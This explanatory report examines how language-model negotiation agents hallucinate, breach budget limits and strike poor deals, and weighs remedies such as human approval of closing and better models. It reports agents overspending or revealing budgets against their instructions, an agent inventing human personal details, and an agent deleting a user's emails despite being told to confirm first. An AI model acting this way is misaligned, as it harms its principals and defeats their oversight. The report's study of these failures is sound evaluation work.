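# Hallucination and unpredictable behaviour in AI negotiation agents, and what they do to deals

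## How a language model negotiates, and how a deal goes wrong

A negotiation agent is a computer program that makes, answers and accepts offers on behalf of a person or company, called the principal. The other side, called the counterpart, may be a human or a machine. The agent's words and decisions come from a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Large companies use negotiation agents to settle terms with suppliers too small to justify a human buyer's time, and since July 2025 American car shoppers have been able to use one to haggle with dealers.

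Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination, and they can respond differently to the same situation on different occasions. In a chat, the result is a wrong answer, but when an agent has the authority to close a deal, a wrong answer can leave the person or company it represents owing money.

### From a prompt to a binding price

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of such agents: a language model at the centre, with a profile, a memory, some means of planning, and tools around it. For a negotiator, the profile is the system prompt, a page or so of standing instructions that give the agent's role, goal and price limits. The memory is mainly the record of messages so far, which the software sends to the model again at every turn because the model keeps nothing between calls. Tools are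 functions the model can call to act outside the conversation, for instance to look up past prices. Bargaining also needs a step that turns words into a commitment, and designers have built this step in quite different ways.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had pairs of agents negotiate the prices of cars, electronics and houses in ordinary prose. The buyer's prompt gives the product, its retail price and a budget that the buyer must not exceed "under any circumstances". The seller's prompt gives the wholesale cost and forbids selling below it. After each exchange, a separate model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, extracts the seller's latest price from the text. GPT-4o also reads the latest messages and returns a single word for acceptance, rejection or continuation. If it returns acceptance, the extracted price becomes the price of the deal. If GPT-4o misread the messages,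 the results would record its error as a mistake by the buyer.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, separate talk from commitment. The seller posts a listing price. The buyer's model then receives its prompt and the history, writes some private reasoning, and issues up to three tool calls, which can look up historical prices, send a message, make an offer, accept or reject the standing offer, or leave. The simulator executes the calls and passes the visible ones to the seller's model, which does the same. The negotiation ends when one side accepts or leaves, or after ten rounds. An agent can write that it "might manage $950" without committing to that price, because only a call to the offer function counts as an offer. Bergemann and colleagues point out that in free text, nobody can be sure whether a price is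 an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market.

Neither design blocks a bad price. Bergemann's simulator records a loss-making acceptance as a violation but lets it stand, because its purpose is to count violations. A developer would have to add a commitment check, which is software that tests an offer or acceptance before it goes out or becomes binding.

Agents also differ in how much they have been prepared for negotiation. A generic model is the general-purpose system that people use to draft letters, with no training in bargaining. A prompted negotiator is the same model given only written instructions. Zhu's agents are of this type, as are those in Bergemann's comparison of five leading models, although the prompt in that comparison is far more elaborate. It includes advice on aggressive opening offers and shrinking concessions, and a routine of checks to run before any commitment.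 Other systems use separate software for part of the work. FishBargain, a selling agent for the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu, has distinct modules for extracting prices, planning the next move and writing the message. In the most extreme version of this approach, an ordinary program sets the number, for example by using a concession rule to compute the next offer from the time left and the principal's limits, and the model only writes the sentences around it.

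Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, left out the approval rules, cost databases, escalation procedures and human sign-offs used in commercial procurement systems, to see how the models behave without them. Failure rates from such experiments are for the model alone, so a company's finished system may do better.

### An $800 seller and a $1,000 buyer

Suppose a seller won't accept less than $800 for a used machine, and a buyer won't pay more than $1,000. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices each would accept rather than walk away. The prices between them form the bargaining range, where both sides gain. At a price *p*, the buyer gains 1,000 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 800. These gains always add up to $200, called the surplus, and the price only determines how it is divided. The buyer's share is (1,000 − *p*) / 200. Neither side knows the other's reservation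 price, so neither knows how large the surplus is or whether there is one.

| Outcome | Price | Buyer | Seller | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | $900 | +$100 | +$100 | $200 |
| Limit violation | $1,050 | −$50 | +$250 | $200 |
| Poor deal within the limits | $990 | +$10 | +$190 | $200 |
| Impasse | none | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Invented warranty | $950 | −$100 | +$150 | $50 |

A deal at $1,050 is a limit violation, meaning a deal outside a bound that the principal set. Because the bound here is also the buyer's reservation price, the deal is loss-making and leaves the buyer $50 worse off than without the machine. Economists call such a deal individually irrational. A limit violation does not always cause a loss. A buyer who would pay $1,000 but gives the agent a budget of $950 suffers a limit violation at $980 and still gains $20. Total surplus, shown in the last column of the table,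 stays at $200 in the row for $1,050 because the seller gains exactly what the buyer overpays. Anyone who judged agents by total surplus, or by how often they reach agreement, would miss this violation.

Researchers also have to decide when a violation has happened. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiation agents, counts one as soon as an agent proposes a price that would cost its own side money, even if nobody accepts it. It separately records a lesser fault when a buyer's agent offers $900 and then lowers its offer to $880.

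The deal at $990 breaks no instruction. The buyer's agent can truthfully report a purchase under budget, even though the seller has taken 95 percent of the surplus. Zhu and colleagues saw one route to such a price in transcripts. The seller's agent asks what the buyer can spend, the buyer's agent reveals it despite instructions not to, and the seller's next offers settle near that number, sometimes above the list price. This is anchoring, in which an early number pulls the final price toward it, and here the number came from the buyer's agent.

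An impasse costs the two sides $200 between them, though the loss appears in no accounts because no money changes hands. A failure to agree counts as an impasse only if a bargaining range existed. If the seller's floor were $1,000 and the buyer's ceiling $800, walking away would be the right result. Bergemann and colleagues set reservation prices of that kind in a third of their 600 test items to see whether agents would refuse. Zhu and colleagues use the term "deadlock" for conversations that reach the limit of thirty rounds without a yes or a no. Deadlocks were especially common among weak buyer models on low budgets. Where the budget was below the seller's cost, a deadlock wasted computing time but lost no surplus.

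In the last row, the $950 price is within both limits, but the seller's agent has promised a two-year warranty that does not exist. Without the warranty, the machine is worth only $850 to this buyer, who therefore loses $100. If the seller has to honour the promise at a cost of, say, $180, the buyer gains $50 and the seller, whose total cost is now $980, loses $30. A program that compared the price with the two limits would approve the deal in either case.

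### What the false statements are about

Bădică and colleagues describe hallucinations as answers that look true but are wrong or fabricated. In a negotiation, sorting them by subject helps because the subject determines where the correct information is recorded.

Some false statements are about the goods or the market. The invented warranty is one example, and a rival quote of $820 that no dealer gave would be another. Someone needs product data or market records from outside the conversation to catch them.

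Other errors concern the state of the talks. A buyer's agent that offered $900 in its second message might write in its fifth that its offer has always been $850. Worse, it might tell its principal that the seller had agreed to $900 when the seller had only promised to think about it. A person or program can catch both errors by checking the message history.

The remaining kind of claim concerns the agent's own authority, such as a statement that the principal has approved $1,100 or that company policy rules out delivery after Friday. Only the principal's instructions can show whether the claim is true, and the counterpart cannot see them. *Project Deal* (2026) shows how little the wording of such a claim reveals. In it, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let agents buy and sell the real belongings of 69 of its employees. One agent, trying to buy nineteen ping-pong balls,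 said its human had allowed it to buy itself a present for under $5. The employee had in fact told the agent to buy itself a gift, although the claim sounds invented.

One agent in the same market did invent facts, but about itself rather than about price or terms. While discussing a day out with a colleague's dog, it apologised for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new home with a "conversation-starting chair situation". Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a human online. The outing went ahead and nobody lost money, but Anthropic takes the episode as a warning about running such a market for real without more safeguards.

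A false statement can also be a deliberate bluff. A seller's agent that can go down to $800 but writes that $950 is its lowest price has stated a falsehood, but bluffing is an old bargaining tactic, and here it serves the principal's goal. A hallucinated floor of $950 would read the same. Only the prompt, and perhaps the agent's private reasoning, could show whether the agent was bluffing or hallucinating.

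### Why the failures arise

The best-established cause of unpredictable behaviour is random sampling. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next word fragment, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. An agent that refuses $1,050 nine times may therefore accept it the tenth time. How often this happens in a given negotiation can only be found by measurement. Anthropic ran two copies of each version of its marketplace to reduce the chance of mistaking luck for a difference between models.

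When a budget exists only as text in a prompt, it is one sentence among many that influence the next word, and no other part of the system checks prices against it. Every buyer in Zhu's experiment was told not to exceed its budget, but agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, still overspent in about 12 percent of negotiations, the highest rate among the nine models. The lack of a separate check explains how a lapse becomes a deal, but it is much less certain why the model lapses.

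Zhu and colleagues blame limited numerical reasoning and failures to follow instructions, but their evidence is correlational. Models that scored higher on a mathematics test also bargained better (a correlation of 0.87), but the link with a test of general knowledge was even stronger (0.93), so we can't conclude that arithmetic in particular is the problem. A model can probably tell that 1,050 is more than 1,000, but compound terms require calculation before it can compare anything. For example, it has to work out that twelve units at $87.50, less 4 percent, plus $60 for delivery, come to $1,068. The contracts in Liang and Xu's experiment were also more demanding, with a quantity and a total payment. The cheapest class of models accepted loss-making contracts in almost a fifth of negotiations, while the strongest accepted practically none. Weak arithmetic could explain this difference, but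 the result doesn't prove it, since strong models are better at nearly everything.

Agreeableness is the most commonly suspected cause. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the behavioural failures of general-purpose models to training that rewards fluency and a pleasant manner, whereas a negotiator needs to stand firm and sometimes say no. They do not test this explanation. The closest thing to a test is in another part of their work, where they trained two open models to bargain. Initial training on example negotiations made the models hold out for better terms and lose more deals. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model according to the outcome, then led them to close more deals on worse terms. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a foolish acceptance. So training can make an agent too eager to close, but the idea that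 ordinary conversational training has done so is still only a plausible conjecture.

The effect of long histories is conjecture too. As messages pile up, the sentence stating the limit makes up less of what the model reads, and old offers lie further back. None of these three experiments varied only the length of the talks. In Liang and Xu's data, the strongest models averaged more rounds than the weakest (3.25 against 2.75) and made fewer loss-making deals, which shows that slightly longer talks need not do harm, though three rounds is still a short history.

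### Where the agents are at work

Companies have gone furthest in using negotiation agents to buy from suppliers. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, report that Walmart lets software agree replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, an expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone has used a system that Revilla and Saenz call semi-autonomous for maintenance and operations contracts. It can accept pre-approved clauses or move prices within set limits, while people make the critical decisions. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) also lists all three companies as using negotiation agents at scale.

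Much of the rest comes from sellers of the software. Pactum, which supplies Walmart, says on its website that its bots have extended payment terms across thousands of Walmart's suppliers, according to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026). Pactum (2026) claims more than fifty large enterprises as customers and says its agents negotiate autonomously within "defined governance frameworks", but gives little detail about those frameworks. Lidovky.cz's *Umělá inteligence nahrazuje už i nákupčí. S revolucí začal řetězec Walmart* dates Walmart's programme to the end of 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared. The programme's early record of closing deals with some 68 percent of the suppliers it approached is therefore little evidence of how today's language models negotiate.

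Consumers have fewer options. CarEdge, an American company, runs an agent that bargains with car dealers for the buyer. Canadian Auto Dealer's *The buyer brings backup* (2026) reports the company's figures of more than 137,000 sessions and roughly $40 million saved, which would be about $290 a session, but warns that nobody has audited them. The agents in *Project Deal* had more autonomy than any of these. They closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without asking their humans for approval. Anthropic adds in a footnote that it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

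Shopping agents that buy at the posted price are more common than ones that haggle. They fall outside the definition of a negotiation agent, but they raise the same question of what to delegate. In October 2026 Walmart announced profiles that let shoppers authorise an AI agent and either approve each purchase or set a spending limit, according to CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. TV3.lt's *Pirks už jus, bet su jūsų nustatyta riba* gives $50, $100 and $200 as example limits. The limit is part of the shopper's Walmart account, so it does not depend on an instruction in the agent's prompt.

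### Five remedies

People who build, buy and study negotiation agents disagree about what to do. Some would let the agent negotiate freely but leave closing to a person, so that nothing is binding until someone has read the terms. Others rely on better models, since the strongest already make far fewer loss-making deals than weak ones. Others think that hasty prompts cause much of the damage, and that current models would bargain well with proper guidance on preparing, conceding and walking away. A more radical proposal is to have a separate program choose every price while the model handles the conversation. Still others would let the model choose its own offers but have ordinary software check each offer and acceptance against the principal's limits before it can bind anyone.

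## The case for keeping a person in charge of closing

People who want a human to close every deal are content to let agents search, compare and haggle. They object to an agent accepting an offer, because that may spend its principal's money, whereas a clumsy message can be followed by a better one. In Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), Jiaxin Pei, one of Zhu's co-authors, says he would not trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase ("Not at all") and doubts that people are "fully ready to delegate" decisions to shopping agents. For now he would use them to look things up.

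His main evidence is the experiment on prompted negotiators that he ran with Zhu and colleagues.

### Nine models and five budgets

The experiment used 100 real products with their actual retail prices. Sellers rarely publish what they pay for their stock, so Zhu and colleagues had a language model estimate each wholesale price from the retail price, the specifications and typical margins. The estimate for a Toyota Camry listed at $26,995 was $21,596, exactly 80 percent of the list price.

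The budget had five levels: above retail, equal to retail, between retail and wholesale, equal to wholesale, and below wholesale. Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba played both roles.

At the lowest budget, no price works for both sides. If the Camry's buyer has $20,000, for example, the buyer overspends at any price above that, and the seller loses money at any price below $21,596. The agents should walk away, and Zhu and colleagues included this budget level to see whether they would.

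### How often the agents broke their limits

The out-of-budget rate is the share of all negotiations that end in a deal above the buyer's budget. The below-wholesale rate is the share that end in a deal below the seller's cost. For both rates, the total includes negotiations that end without a deal.

| Model | Above the buyer's budget | Below the seller's cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
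| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

Every model made errors. Even o4-mini, which made the fewest sales below cost, overspent in almost 3 percent of its negotiations as a buyer. Stanford HAI describes one case in which a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally costs $1,000. The agent got a discount and bought it for $900.

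These averages understate the risk for a buyer on a tight budget. No model overspent when its budget was equal to the retail price or higher, so all the violations came from the other three levels, where the instruction was the only safeguard against a bad price. If each level carries equal weight, Qwen2.5-7B broke those three budgets in nearly 20 percent of negotiations, and GPT-4.1 in 3.6 percent. Gilbert + Tobin's *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, a law firm's account of the experiment, gives similar figures for Qwen2.5-7B: 18.7 percent on the middle budget and 20.2 percent on the lowest.

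Measuring below-wholesale sales as a share of all negotiations also makes models that seldom close look safer. GPT-4o-mini reached a deal in only about 37 percent of its negotiations as a seller, according to a chart that Gilbert + Tobin reproduce. Its below-wholesale rate of 1.79 percent would then mean that nearly 5 percent of its sales lost money.

Sellers, too, failed mostly under pressure. When the buyer's budget was below cost, Qwen2.5-7B sold at a loss in almost 18.5 percent of cases. Even o4-mini, which never sold below cost at any other budget level, sometimes did so at this one.

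### Deals that stayed within the budget

Zhu and colleagues measured the overpayment rate, which is the share of completed deals in which the buyer pays more than the retail price. It was zero for the two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, but the other four models all overpaid at times, mostly when they had the highest budget. Often the agent had revealed its budget first, and it accepted the inflated price without objecting even though its prompt included the retail price.

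Deadlocks, where talks ran out of rounds, happened because some buyer agents kept asking for a lower price long after the seller had named its lowest. A person who expected the agent to either buy or refuse would get neither outcome.

Zhu and colleagues also describe early settlement, in which an agent with a large budget tends to accept the first price that falls within it. They measure the discount as (retail price − final price) / retail price, and the average discount was almost 9 percentage points lower at the least favourable budget level than at the most favourable. Part of that gap comes from the budgets themselves, because a buyer whose budget is 10 percent below retail must get a discount of at least 10 percent to stay within it. The gap therefore overstates how much less effort agents with larger budgets put into bargaining, but a principal still has some reason not to give an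 agent a higher budget than it needs.

### What a weak agent cost its user

Zhu and colleagues measured how much the choice of model affected the price, using 39 cases that all seven of their model pairings had completed. With DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, buyers got an average of 6.11 percent off the retail price. When GPT-3.5 or one of the two Qwen models bought from DeepSeek-R1, the buyer paid 1 to 2 percent more.

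Weak sellers did much worse, taking in 7 to 14 percent less than the baseline when selling to DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-3.5 came last. These figures compare sale prices, although Zhu and colleagues call the difference lost profit, and the percentage loss in profit would be far greater. At the baseline discount, the Camry would sell for about $25,350 and earn the seller $3,750. At GPT-3.5's average discount of 17.35 percent, it would sell for about $22,310 and earn $715, so the seller would lose four-fifths of the profit without breaking any limit.

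When Zhu and colleagues had six models from the Qwen2.5 family negotiate with each other, the larger ones again got better deals, both as buyers and as sellers.

### How far the numbers carry

The developers of all nine models have since released successors, which may well make fewer mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that better bargainers had fewer failures overall (a correlation of −0.67), but they based that figure on six models, too few to rule out chance.

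The researchers also left their prompts mostly untuned to see how the models behave with little help. The results are therefore a fair guide to what a consumer who types a few lines of instructions can expect, but a poorer guide for a company that has spent months on its instructions.

Errors in the estimated wholesale prices would affect the profit figures but not the violation rates. An agent told not to sell below $21,596 has broken its instruction if it sells at $21,000, whatever Toyota's dealers really pay.

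GPT-4o's reading of prices and acceptances from the messages is a bigger worry. If it misread one negotiation in two hundred, those errors alone could produce rates as low as those of the best models. It was also instructed to ignore the price of extras, so the results may have missed some real overspending. A buyer who agreed to pay $15,500 for a car and $1,200 for a warranty would be recorded as paying $15,500.

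At the lowest budget, every deal is a violation. The overall rates therefore depend on how often buyers approach sellers they can't afford, and nobody knows how often real buyers do this. The published version of the work is a single page in the volume of a November 2025 workshop.

Together, these findings are good evidence against letting a small model with a short prompt spend money unsupervised, but weak evidence about the best current models.

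### Which deals a person should see

A company could send every deal to a person, as Maersk does with its final agreements, but most designs send only some. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" in which rules first block forbidden actions. Other rules then let low-risk actions through, and a person decides on the rest. An action's risk depends on whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it would do if it were wrong.

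For a purchasing agent, the gate might block any price over budget and let through a routine reorder that the company can still cancel. A person would see deals that are large, unfamiliar (with a new supplier, say, or a clause the company has never signed), or outside policy (such as payment due sooner than usual).

Deal size is the easiest of these tests to apply, but the results above suggest that it would miss many of the failures. Agents broke their limits when the budget was tight, which can happen with a phone as well as a house. They also paid above retail when they had money to spare. A rule based on those findings would bring in a person when the price comes close to the limit or rises above the list price, whatever the size of the deal.

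Software outside the model has to hold the deal until the person answers, much as a commitment check would. An instruction in the prompt isn't enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete messages from her real inbox. The agent did not stop when she told it to.

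### What the reviewer needs on the screen

Suppose the buyer's agent from the earlier example, which has a limit of $1,000, asks for permission to accept a price of $950. Three messages earlier, the agent agreed to pay $80 for delivery, so the purchase will cost $1,030. A reviewer who sees only this request will approve it because $950 is under the limit.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an agent proposed in email, document and procurement tasks. Each volunteer made twelve decisions on one of four screens, and half the actions violated a restriction the user had set at the start.

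| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers who saw only a short description approved more than half of the actions they should have stopped. Most of the improvement came from giving them the facts. Spelling out the consequence as well seemed to help further, but with 20 people per screen the effect is uncertain, with a plausible range from 20 points better to 4 points worse. It made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such actions whether the screen gave only the facts or also the consequence.

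Hossain and colleagues took the facts on the screen from a separate record of what the agent had done, rather than from the agent's own account. This matters in a negotiation because an agent that misremembers the seller's offer will also misreport it to the reviewer. They also tied each approval to the exact terms the reviewer saw, so any later change required another review. For a purchase, the screen would show the limit in the principal's own words, the total cost with delivery and extras, and the messages in which the seller agreed to it.

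The reviewer should also see the retail price and what the company paid last time. The volunteers were checking actions against a stated restriction, which is more like checking whether an agent went over budget than judging whether it got a good price. A reviewer who knows only that the agent stayed under budget has no reason to object to a deal at $990.

### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

Yan tested people more like ordinary shoppers. In her study, 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which nobody had asked for. One group had to approve every action, and they let through 40 percent of the unrequested ones, including about a third of the small purchases (a $12 travel insurance policy and a $25 airport lounge pass). They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

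Fatigue is the usual explanation for repeated approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that they may reflect tiredness and pressure to deliver, and offers little support for the idea that they show growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the users' settings approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the action would do.

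But fatigue can't be the only cause. In Yan's second group, a model handled eight harmless actions itself, leaving people with ten decisions instead of eighteen. They approved 46 percent of the unrequested actions, so a shorter queue did not make them stricter. A third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Four in five of their rules were "ask". When the assistant did ask, they approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions. Setting an "ask" rule seems to have felt like making a decision, although it only postponed the decision until the assistant asked.

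Yan's participants had no money of their own at stake, and some of the extra actions were arguably helpful, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which almost everyone approved. A professional buyer with a budget to protect may well be stricter. Still, the result casts some doubt on asking a person as a safeguard.

Reviewers also refuse good deals. Suppose an agent closes 1,000 deals and breaks a limit in 20 of them, close to GPT-4.1's rate as a buyer. At the rates Hossain and colleagues found for their best screen, reviewers would stop about 15 of the 20 bad deals and refuse about 140 of the 980 good ones. With the short description, they would stop nine bad deals and refuse about 80 good ones. Reviewers who rarely see a bad deal would probably refuse fewer of both kinds, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger then. A refusal should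 send the agent back to ask for better terms, because a reviewer who can only reject deals may destroy more value than the agent does.

### Contracts too small to read

Pei's advice suits someone who buys a car every few years, because reading the terms takes only a few minutes and the sum is large. It is less practical for a company that signs thousands of contracts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, point to Walmart, which uses automated negotiation to conclude binding contracts with thousands of minor suppliers because its human buyers lack the capacity. Requiring a person to read every contract would bring back the capacity problem that automation was meant to solve.

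This is a serious objection, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *p* be the chance that a deal is bad, *c* the chance that a reviewer catches it, *L* the loss it would cause and *r* the cost of the review. Leaving aside good deals that reviewers refuse, a review pays for itself only if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*.

Suppose 2 percent of deals are bad, a bad deal loses a tenth of the contract's value, and a review costs $30 of someone's time. Suppose also that reviewers catch three-quarters of bad deals, roughly the rate on the best of the four screens. Reviewing a $10,000 contract then saves $15 on average, half of what it costs. The review breaks even on a $20,000 contract. With the short description, where reviewers caught 45 percent of bad deals, the break-even point rises to about $33,000.

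Without the agent, nobody would negotiate these contracts and the company would accept the supplier's standard terms, so the comparison also has to include what the agent saves. If it saves 2 percent on the $10,000 contract, that is $200, against an expected loss of $20 from its mistakes. A company that refused to let the agent close would therefore be $180 worse off on average.

Those who favour a threshold accept all of this. They would send large contracts to a person and let the agent close small ones, provided something caps the loss. Anthropic's office marketplace worked this way on a tiny scale, with a budget of $100 for each employee. A company can use the break-even calculation to estimate where to set the threshold at first, then move it once it knows how often its own agent goes wrong.

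Small losses below the threshold can still add up. A company's agents usually share one model and one prompt, so if one makes a mistake, the others may repeat it. Overpaying by $40 on each of 5,000 contracts would cost $200,000, and no reviewer would see any of it. Suppliers may also work out the threshold and split a $21,000 contract into three of $7,000 to avoid review. A company can guard against both problems by capping the total the agent may commit per supplier and per week, and by having someone read a random sample of the deals below the threshold.

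## The case for better models

A company that can't afford to read its small contracts could use an agent that makes fewer mistakes. People who favour this remedy blame the failures described so far on weak models, or on models that nobody trained to bargain, and expect the failures to shrink as models improve. The remedy is easy to apply, because moving an agent to a newer model often means changing one line of configuration.

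Advocates of better models get their best evidence from Liang and Xu, who ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Economists had already worked out how two perfectly rational parties would bargain in this situation, so Liang and Xu could measure the agents against a fixed standard.

### A supply contract with a known solution

A buyer orders goods from a seller and resells them at $60 each. Each unit costs the seller $30 to make. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40), while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. The agents take turns proposing a contract for a quantity and a total payment. If they haven't agreed after ten rounds, both earn nothing.

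Checking such a contract takes more than comparing a price with a budget. Suppose a buyer with high demand orders 80 units to sell at $60 each. Actual demand varies around 80, with a standard deviation of 10, so some stock may go unsold and average sales are about 76 units. Expected revenue is therefore about $4,560, rather than the $4,800 the buyer would earn by selling all 80. The goods cost $2,400 to make, so the expected surplus is about $2,160, and any payment between $2,400 and $4,560 gives both sides a profit on average. A buyer's agent that failed to account for unsold stock might agree to pay $4,700 and report a profit of $100, although the contract would lose the buyer about $140 on average.

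The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own strategy and each side draws sensible conclusions from the other's offers. Qi Feng and colleagues derived it in 2015 for talks that the seller opens, and Liang and Xu derived it for talks that the buyer opens. A rational seller who moves first offers a contract that suits only a buyer with high demand, who accepts at once. A buyer with low demand refuses, which reveals the low demand, and makes a counteroffer that settles the deal in the second round. When the buyer moves first, the opening offer already reveals the level of demand, and the seller accepts it. Across all the test conditions, rational parties would need 1.25 rounds on average.

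The agents' prompts contained all the numbers and profit formulas, and an instruction not to accept a loss-making contract. They contained nothing about the equilibrium strategy. In the main part of the audit, each model bargained with a copy of itself 240 times. The other runs paired different models or changed one feature of the set-up.

As in the consumer experiment, a language model extracted the final terms from each conversation. This time, a second model from a different company checked its accuracy by rereading 300 of the negotiations. The two models always agreed on whether there had been a deal and disagreed about the payment only once.

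### Almost no losses at the top

| Models | Deals reached | Loss-making deals | Surplus captured | Rounds | Surplus after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 100.0% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier (GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B) | 99.9% | 0.6% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 68.0% |
| Baseline (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B) | 96.8% | 19.2% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 65.4% |
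| All nine | 98.9% | 6.5% | 95.4% | 2.98 | 66.2% |
| Rational parties | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.25 | 96.4% |

Loss-making deals drop abruptly from the baseline models to the stronger ones, mostly because two of the three baseline models made so many. GPT-4o-mini made a loss-making deal in 36.2 percent of cases and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0 percent, but the third, Gemini-2.5-Flash, did so in only 2.9 percent. Gemini-2.5-Flash and all six stronger models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Liang and Xu suspect that reasoning makes the difference, but they can't be sure because the two models without it are also the oldest in the set.

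Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, testing five models as buyers with reasoning switched on and off. Each version negotiated the price of a product 512 times. Every model was less likely to offer more than its budget with reasoning on. The rate fell from 25.4 to 6.3 percent for Qwen3-30B, from 9.8 to 0.8 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and from 1.6 percent to zero for DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-5.4 went from four cases to none, and gpt-oss-120b from two to one. The last two changes are too small to mean much, but the five results together are good evidence that reasoning itself helps.

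The pattern of errors fits this explanation. In Liang and Xu's data, buyers accepted loss-making contracts more often than sellers did (5.1 percent versus 1.4 percent). A seller only has to multiply the quantity by $30 to check a contract, whereas a buyer has to estimate sales under uncertain demand. However, a wrong calculation and an ignored instruction look the same in the results and cost the principal the same amount.

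The flagship models made no loss-making deals in 720 negotiations, but they were all negotiating against copies of themselves, and the result doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. When Liang and Xu paired flagship models from different companies, three of the 1,440 deals were loss-making, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. That rate, one in 480, is still far below every rate in the consumer experiment except GPT-4o-mini's as a buyer.

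### Slower agreement

The strongest models took the longest to agree. To measure what this might cost, Liang and Xu gave each side a patience setting, a number that multiplies its profit once for every round after the first. At a setting of 0.9, a profit agreed in the third round counts for 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent of its face value. By this measure, delay cost the agents between 21 and 34 percent of the available surplus, depending on the settings. The deduction also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3-Max captured 98.7 percent of the surplus before the deduction and 50.8 percent after it, the worst result of the nine models. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a baseline model, had the best result after the deduction, at 79.3 percent.

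Few companies would lose this much, since a round between two models takes seconds. Liang and Xu call the deduction a stress test. The deduction would matter more where a person has to approve each offer, because every extra round would add another wait.

The opening offers help explain the delay. Sellers who moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, halfway between what the two kinds of buyer need. A rational seller would instead have made an offer that separated the two kinds. The agents then found good terms by trial and error. When Liang and Xu removed every mention of patience from the prompts, the talks grew even longer, from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, but the weaker models still made the most loss-making deals.

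### Who keeps the surplus

A model that creates more surplus doesn't necessarily win more of it for its principal. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer kept an average of 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. Pairing the three flagship models with each other produced these results:

| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share of the surplus |
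|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.2 | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3-Pro | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Max | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Qwen3-Max | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | GPT-5.2 | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | Gemini-3-Pro | 79.0% |

A company selling through Qwen3-Max would keep 21 percent of the surplus against a Gemini buyer, while one selling through Gemini-3-Pro would keep 57 percent against a GPT-5.2 buyer. All three are their makers' best models in the audit, so a capability ranking would not have predicted the gap. Liang and Xu found that Gemini-3-Pro's opening offers would give it 82 to 92 percent of the surplus, whereas Qwen3-Max tends to add a modest margin to its costs when selling. They can't say what in the companies' training produces this behaviour.

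When both models came from the same company, the stronger one did earn more. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 when selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when selling to GPT-5.2.

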